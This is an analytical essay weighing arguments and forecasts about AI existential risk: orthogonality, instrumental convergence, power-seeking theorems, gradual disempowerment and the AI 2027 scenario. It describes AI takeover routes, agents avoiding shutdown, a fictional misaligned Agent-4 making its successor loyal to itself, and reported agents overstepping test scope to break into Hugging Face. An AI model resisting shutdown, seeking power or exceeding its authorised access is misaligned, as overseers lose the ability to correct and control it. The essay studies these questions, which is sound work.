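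The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses some people of starting from this modest claim and then talking as if hostile AI were probable. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes the two claims. On his account, orthogonality only removes one reason for confidence. The argument also needs the premise that aligning AI is hard, or at least that developers can't be sure they have succeeded before releasing a system.

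Instrumental convergence concerns the means. Bostrom's candidates include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gaining resources and becoming more intelligent. Whatever an AI wants, it will usually get more of it if nobody switches it off. The route from there to conflict has five steps:

1. Developers build a very capable AI whose final goal differs from the one they intended.
2. The AI works out that it will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and controls more resources.
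3. People can switch it off, and they want the same energy, land and computers.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to take away their ability to interfere.
5. If it is capable enough to succeed, humanity loses control of its future.

The AI doesn't have to hate anyone for this to happen. But step 4 doesn't follow from a desire for power alone, because one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and they are so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, so the danger depends a lot on how far the AI's goals are from ours.

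### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that each premise is true in some sense of "intelligence", but that the two premises require different senses.

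In the premise about superintelligence, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could realize that this was foolish, so a mind much better than ours at everything should be able to do the same. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. That ability can serve any goal, but it may not be dangerous. AlphaZero, for example, is superhuman at chess and Go but has no information about the world beyond the board.

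Müller and Cannon's main example is a superintelligent Go player. People who worry about AI expect that such a machine might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that killing everybody is bad. They find it arbitrary to allow the machine one kind of thought and not the other.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine can have both kinds of thought, but that it would use its present goal to judge whether another goal would be better. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip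 it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then agree to become a conservationist, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

If this is right, instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, provided that it works across the whole world and not only on a Go board. But the reply depends on the machine having a fixed final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to maximise paperclips. That answer makes goal stability true by definition, so it doesn't show whether real AI systems have goals of this kind. Häggström also leaves open some questions about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If grasping those truths were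 enough to motivate any mind, a superintelligence might give up its goal of maximising paperclips.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, attacks goal preservation more directly. It argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to its goals, and that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it doesn't violate that requirement. An obvious reply is that the agent chooses to drop the goal while it still wants paperclips and can foresee that doing so will mean fewer of them. Gallow supports that side in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards keeping one's desires, even if those desires are random.

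The charge that the argument confuses two senses of "intelligence" seems to fail, because even people can understand what is right without being moved by it. A con artist may understand perfectly well why fraud is wrong. But Müller and Cannon's objection still raises the question of whether the training that gives an AI its grasp of ethics also tends to give it ethical goals, which can't be settled by orthogonality.

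### A theorem about power

Some researchers have tried to prove that most agents would seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down permanently and entering a room with three states, where it can move freely and stay in any state. Shutdown and the three room states each carry a different reward, and the agent cares about the long run, so it goes wherever the reward is highest. There are 24 ways to distribute the four rewards. The highest reward falls on shutdown in six of them, and the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18. If the room had 99 states, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

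Informally, the theorem is that when one choice leads to everything another choice offers, apart from the labels on the states, and possibly to more, it is the best choice under at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5. The power of a state in the three-state room approaches 0.75 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can settle in whichever of the three states has the highest reward.

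The mathematics assumes an agent that always acts optimally in a world with finitely many states. Using the result to predict what real AI will do requires the much larger assumption that all arrangements of the rewards are about equally likely. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner warned that his results at the time didn't quite show that agents tend to seek control over the future, and he called one of the relationships he had found "a bit tautological".

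### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, begins by distinguishing finding something useful from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict catastrophe, a defender of the argument has to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

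He doesn't think the theorem shows this. It concerns agents that avoid shutdown, and an agent could avoid shutdown without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they give little argument for it. Under their definition, an agent also gains power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales.

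Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent cannot leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 97% of arrangements, so by the same reasoning nearly all agents would go there and stay. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting sheep in another, then counting states is a bad way to predict behaviour, including behaviour around shutdown.

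A defender could answer that options in the real world differ in more than their labels, since money and computing power help with many of the tasks that companies train AI to do. That is plausible, but it is an argument about the goals that training produces, and a theorem about every possible arrangement of rewards gives it little support.

Thorstad shows why this matters in his last objection. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 rearrangements of these values, he would prefer one of the crimes. That is the same 75% as in the three-state room example, but nobody would conclude that he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. His values came from his genes, his upbringing and his own thinking, not from a random draw. An AI's values come from its training, so we can learn little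 about the chance of getting a dangerous value system by counting how many could exist. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast, though it gives no reason to think that training will go well.

### Gallow and Tarsney on random goals

Gallow also starts with random desires and reaches a mixed result. Besides the bias towards keeping one's desires, he finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. In an earlier draft, he explains that keeping more choices open counts in favour of an early action because the action is then part of more plans, but also counts against it because the future becomes less predictable. He has "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular case.

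According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might leave an AI with fewer options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. But people are unpredictable, so an agent that disliked leaving things to chance might want more control over them. Assuming that the AI's desires are random doesn't determine which consideration would matter more.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Nate Sharadin, challenges another part of Bostrom's definition, the idea that resources "promote" a goal. That idea depends on what it means to promote a goal. The natural account is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor a rival one supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

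Tarsney is more sympathetic, although he responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time and imagines an agent that maximises expected utility over final outcomes but has random preferences among them. He defines power as the range of outcome probabilities that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position widens that range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least some risk to get there.

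That gives some support to Bostrom's examples. A destroyed AI has only one possible future, and it could usually have reached roughly the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Survival therefore rarely reduces its options and normally adds to them.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine at about 8% each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

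| Agent | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to obtain the best. No single definition of "more power" predicts both choices, so someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which option it will prefer.

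Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes much stronger when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about the one it likes best, whatever that is. But in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power and grabbing power is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI would do. Thorstad's comparison with bank robbers is less convincing for a superintelligence than for a weaker system, since hardly anyone has been in a position to take over the world safely. Tarsney stresses that he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he isn't sure that alignment will be hard.

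### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have known for years that AI systems can learn goals nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand instructions and morality much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

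A model's answers to hypothetical questions are better evidence of what it knows about ethics than of what it will do in the middle of a difficult task. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests went beyond their intended scope and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. So misaligned behaviour is no longer confined to toy systems, and a model's ability to explain why a limit exists does not ensure that it will keep to that limit.

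AI companies have reached different judgments about their newest models. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, as "low".

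These judgments are compatible, because they concern different models and because a model that often oversteps small limits may still be very unlikely to cause a disaster. Both companies were assessing their own products, but OpenAI's decision went against its commercial interest, so it is somewhat more convincing than a favourable rating would be. The decision also shows that a developer can find a problem before release and act on it, as Carlsmith hoped when he discussed ordinary testing.

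None of this evidence shows that a superintelligence would seek power over humanity. An agent that cheats or breaks into a computer system during a test may have learned only that doing so raises its score. This behaviour is instrumental, but it serves a narrow task, and better training might remove it. It doesn't show that the agent has lasting goals of its own, let alone that it wants to control the world.

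Good test results also have limits. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. Among the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues think one company could run, a 0.3% rate would mean 60,000 misbehaving copies. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Today's models know, or could work out, that people can stop them. A superintelligence might have a chance at nearly absolute power, which is the situation where Tarsney's prediction is strongest, and nobody can safely test a system in that position. Thorstad himself acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have a reason to hide it.

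### Arguments that skip a stage

Some arguments for catastrophe don't require superintelligence. Carlsmith's is one, since his APS systems need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that bring power. Many copies of such a system might be hard to remove once they had escaped. Chan and colleagues suggest that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers and form persistent networks that act against human interests.

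Surviving is much easier than taking over, though. Criminal groups and computer viruses have survived for years despite efforts to remove them, but they haven't disempowered humanity. To take over, an AI no cleverer than its opponents would need some other advantage, such as numbers, speed or control of something people can't do without. The more of these advantages someone assumes, the closer they come to assuming what Bostrom would call superintelligence through speed or numbers.

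*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different path to catastrophe, in which no AI has to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. Each company or ministry might adopt AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refused would fall behind. As this happened, people would lose the bargaining power they could have used to reverse it.

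The usual objection is that people would notice and could respond, since they would still have votes and property, and a slow change would give them time to pass laws or tax the owners of AI. Earlier machines also replaced workers without making people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues can reasonably answer that earlier machines always left important work that only people could do, and that votes and property rights matter only while someone enforces them. But this answer assumes that AI will replace people in nearly all the roles that give them influence. The argument therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or superintelligence, but it still depends on the wide adoption of something close to AGI. The slow adoption described in the previous section is evidence against this happening soon.

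Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) requires even less. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up and interact. For example, manipulation could weaken trust in elections while cyberattacks damage infrastructure and job losses cause unrest. Society would become less resilient until a shock it could once have survived caused an irreversible collapse.

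Existing AI can cause many of these smaller harms, so this argument has the least speculative beginning. Its weak point is the last step, from accumulated harms to existential catastrophe. Societies have recovered from plagues and world wars, and an accumulation of serious problems isn't an existential catastrophe unless something prevents recovery. Kasirzadeh would need to explain where the point of no return is, and how much of the damage would not have happened without AI.

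The table compares what each argument needs.

| Argument | AGI | Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence | AI that seeks power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The classic sequence | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Carlsmith's premises | Not in every field | No | No | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Accumulative risk | No | No | No | No |

Objections to Turner's theorem don't affect the arguments in the last two rows, which don't depend on an AI's goals. If intelligence explosions are impossible, the arguments below the first row could still hold, though people would probably have more time to respond.

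### Three dangers of rapid progress

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from AI. Some of these ways depend on superintelligence more than others.

One danger, which does not require superintelligence, is that AI's abilities grow faster than society can adapt. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders might both benefit from AI and keep pace with each other, although human organisations could still slow the defenders down. Defence is harder in biology. AI might help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Even a model that was good only at biology could cause this problem if developers built it before they had safeguards against misuse.

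Another danger is that people lose oversight and control of AI. The early stages require only AI that does research faster than people can check it. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skills to spot mistakes, and a misaligned system could "poison" its successors by interfering with their development. Chan and colleagues mention the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as an extreme outcome. For that to happen, AI would have to defeat determined human efforts to regain control, which is much easier to imagine with superintelligence than without it.

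The third danger is that some *people* become too powerful. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and outperform the rest. A country might turn a modest lead in AI into decisive military superiority, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A leader whose government ran on AI would need fewer officials to cooperate, which would make it easier to seize power. Perfectly obedient AI would make this danger worse. Gaining military superiority may require AI that is superhuman at something like cyberwarfare, but replacing officials requires only AI that does their jobs reliably.

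Chan and colleagues list several reasons why these dangers might not occur. AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would give people more time. It could also speed up safety research, and if new abilities spread quickly, perhaps no single group would gain a decisive lead. An intelligence explosion would leave less time for all of this, so Thorstad's doubts about acceleration are relevant even to the dangers that don't require superintelligence.

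### The charge of retreat

The Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* discusses Thorstad's complaint that people keep "backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". Someone predicts runaway growth and machines vastly more intelligent than people, then responds to objections by saying that a few years of fast progress or many ordinary AI workers would be dangerous enough.

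This is partly true. In Gallow's summary, Bostrom argued in 2014 that instrumental convergence gives reason to expect existential catastrophe as "the default outcome" of building superintelligence. Davidson's weaker form of the singularity hypothesis appeared after Thorstad had criticised the strong one. A defender of orthogonality may likewise argue that hostile AI is likely but, when challenged, defend only the claim that it is possible.

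The reply is that the weaker claims were always sufficient, and for some writers this is accurate. Carlsmith published his premises, which need no superintelligence, in 2021, the year before Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis, so he did not retreat to them from a stronger position. Thorstad argues that such arguments become harder to make without the singularity hypothesis and would need separate treatment, but he doesn't deny that they could work.

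A weaker claim may be enough, depending on what it has to support. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. A much smaller chance of catastrophe could still justify safety research or emergency planning, but not the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

A person who gives up a strong claim should also lower their estimate of the risk. Suppose someone thinks that an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it happens and 4% if it doesn't. Their total is 12%. If Thorstad persuades them that the explosion has only a 10% chance, the total falls to 5.6%. Thorstad can reasonably object to anyone who accepts his arguments and still says 12%, and a defender can reasonably object to a critic who thinks that refuting the explosion brings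 the risk down to nothing.

Dropping superintelligence from the argument also weakens the case that AI would seek power, since Tarsney's prediction is strongest for agents that could gain almost complete control. Defenders who argue that weaker systems would seek power therefore need more evidence about the goals that training produces. Those who rely on gradual disempowerment or on people misusing AI don't need this extra evidence, but they have to show that the losses would be permanent.

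## Dated forecasts of the sequence and how they have fared

None of the four steps has a date, so a defender of the argument can wait indefinitely for it to come true. Some forecasters have risked naming dates. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the whole sequence as a story, from clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. They warned that much of it was guesswork. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

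### The scenario

The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed-up of progress in algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates much routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: Agent-3 does the job of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply | 4 times |
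| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: AI does the same for the whole job of AI research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people | 50 times |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human one | 250 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

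A speed-up of 4 means OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in four weeks without AI. Chips don't arrive any sooner, so Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would only about double the overall rate of AI progress.

In the story, training rewards Agent-4 more reliably for succeeding at tasks than for being honest. Agent-4 becomes misaligned and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In one of the story's two endings, the race with China continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, a change of policy prevents that.

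### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated how fast AI would advance after March 2027. They first estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or extra computing power. Their central estimates were 4 years from the coder to the AI researcher (with a 15% chance that there is no gap), 19 years from there to the superintelligent researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence. They then adjusted these times for AI speeding up the work.

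At a constant speed-up of 25, nineteen years (228 months) of work would take about nine months, and at 250 it would take less than one. If the speed-up climbs smoothly from 25 to 250 as the work proceeds, it would take about three and a half months, close to the four months between the model's median dates for these two milestones, July and November 2027.

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human research, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the 25-fold speed-up mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. Their 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years. Even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. That range includes the story's December date, but it is wide enough to include nearly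 any other proposed date too.

### When the coder arrives

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolates METR's time horizon, starting from the 15-minute tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time and doubling every 4.5 months until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic estimated that length at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years. Each assigned a 40% or 45% probability to every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and most of the rest to steady doubling.

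The other method, which Lifland trusts more, starts by guessing when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as very large codebases, vague instructions and several projects at once. Lifland's central estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Both methods then shorten their forecasts to account for AI helping with the research along the way.

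| Median date for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | Professional forecasters at FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | |
| RE-Bench plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

None of the scenario's writers had an overall median of 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, one of the writers, explained why they kept that year. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and changing the story would have been annoying. A year can be the most likely one even if most of the probability falls in later years. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning about a one in five chance of events moving at least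 that quickly.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed attack on these calculations is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The critique covers the code as well as the text, and its main objection is to the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, n doublings take

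4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months,

which never exceeds 45. After 45 months the horizon is infinite, so this is another case of Ord's singular growth. The table leaves out the extra speed-up from AI's help with research.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
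| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 million years of work | 33 | 148 months | 44 months |

On the shrinking curve, raising the requirement from ten years of work to a million years delays the superhuman coder by only seven months. The starting point hardly matters either. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the 4.5 months and the 10%, and Lifland and Jurkovic had treated the 10% as exactly known.

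The charge is weaker against the forecast as a whole, because more than half of the simulations didn't use this curve. When a Reddit user reran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, which is absurd, but the median moved to 2035. The data did affect the median, though much less than it should have.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's results. Both bend upwards, both have three adjustable numbers, and they match the data about equally well. But one reaches infinity by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. With only eleven data points, the fit can't tell a forecaster which to choose, so the choice has to rest on theory. Lifland and Jurkovic's main theoretical reason was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to take less new skill than going from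 one day to two. titotal doubted this, since AI learns from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

Later measurements only partly support the curve with a shrinking doubling time. That curve implies a doubling time of about 2.5 months by November 2026. The figure reported that month was 3.6 months, between the curve's value and the constant 4.5 months. However, the reported figure is an average over some earlier period, and the original 4.5 could easily have been wrong.

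Other complaints concerned the presentation. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates each forecaster had chosen by judgment. A widely shared graph, which Alexander called the scenario's prediction, didn't come from the model. Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

### What the authors changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after criticism from others. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the other. Most of the change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the first and 8 to the second. Allowing for uncertainty about the 10% added only one month to each, and it doesn't answer titotal's objection, because a curve with a slightly different percentage still reaches infinity. But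 the relative size of these changes suggests that the assumed speed-up from AI research was at least as big a problem as the shape of the curve.

In December 2025 the forecasters reported a bug in the same part of the calculation. In their example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. Fixing it moved the median by about nine months. They also added a notice that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment. That month they replaced the whole model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated.

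The authors defended their model overall as the least bad available and said that publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts most of the critique but argues that a flawed model can still be useful. Its writer had already set the chance of the shrinking curve to about zero when running the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Both points are fair, but a poor model can also be worse than none if its precision makes people more confident. A change of method moved this model's forecast by three to five years, so the calculations give little support to any particular year.

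### The record so far

In February 2026, AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The graders reached 65% by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions behind the figure concern computing power. A simple average gives 75%. The group's later estimates of the pace were higher, at 75% and at 70–90%.

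Several of the results are informative on their own:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, up from 72%. An audit by OpenAI has since found faulty tests in many of the problems that models kept failing, so the benchmark may be partly to blame.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
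- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.
- The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not three to nine.

The writers calculated new dates by dividing the scenario's timeline by the pace of progress. In the scenario, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up 2027, or roughly months 21 to 33 after publication. At a pace of 65%, that becomes months 32 to 51, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it becomes spring 2027 to spring 2028. The writers expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they set their own range later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

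By then Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Kokotajlo's date for the start of the intelligence explosion had slipped by about two years in less than two years, although the events he was dating had changed slightly. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but a sceptic would also expect the date to move about a year later with each year that passes.

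The scenario's predictions for 2026 have also had mixed results. Its leading company had $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion a year, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In the scenario, AI also made software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. The rough calculation from Anthropic's August figures gave about 1.35.

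### Early milestones and later ones

A forecast whose first few stages come true deserves some credit, but less if people who reject the later stages would have predicted the same thing. Many sceptics also expected better coding agents, bigger data centres and more revenue in 2025.

Suppose someone gives the fast sequence a 30% chance, and thinks the 2025 milestones were 80% likely if that sequence is right and 60% likely if AI is progressing in a slower, more ordinary way. Seeing the milestones come true raises the 30% to only 36%. A measured 25-fold speed-up of research would be much stronger evidence. If it had a 50% chance on the fast sequence and a 1% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise the 30% to about 96%.

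The feedback loop also has very little effect early in the story. AI makes research only 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, so the predictions for 2025 mostly test whether existing trends continued. The speed-up itself tests the loop most directly, and that prediction did badly. AI Futures Project explained that it had set its starting estimate too high, and had done so before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Its estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said the low score mostly reflected this correction, not slow growth. That may well be right, but it means the forecasters had misjudged the most important number in their model when they could in principle have measured it.

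A correct benchmark forecast also does not help settle whether benchmarks measure what AGI requires. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies this question as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

### Why a detailed story feels probable

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The second group gave much higher probabilities, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. People make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, because a suspension is easier to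 imagine when an invasion causes it.

*AI 2027* links many of its events by cause. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, the theft intensifies the race, and the race is why nobody slows down when Agent-4 starts to look dangerous. Each event makes the next more believable, but every added detail lowers the probability of the whole story. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are useful to think through even when a particular one is unlikely.

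Another advantage of specific claims is that people can check them. Nobody could have calculated a 65% pace for a forecast that said only that AI would "advance rapidly". As with Carlsmith's premises, the conclusion can be true even if parts of the story are false. For example, superintelligence might still arrive by 2030 even if no spy steals Agent-2.

### Other forecasts and what they are about

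Larger groups have given later dates, often for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median date among its superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

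Because of this condition, someone who accepts both of the experts' numbers puts the probability of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), so their unconditional median is later than 2050.

Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI, and the more demanding one must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

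| Forecast | Event | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Lifland, February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
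| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about survey medians. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events ought to happen at about the same time, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The researchers clearly had no settled view that would give consistent answers to both questions. Much of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2029 and the institute's 2050 comes from their different definitions. A company could automate all of its coding long before AI outperformed nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and teachers. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence within about a year of the automated coder.

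Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the forecast precisely enough to test and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also credits the company for making a prediction at all.

### Errors in both directions

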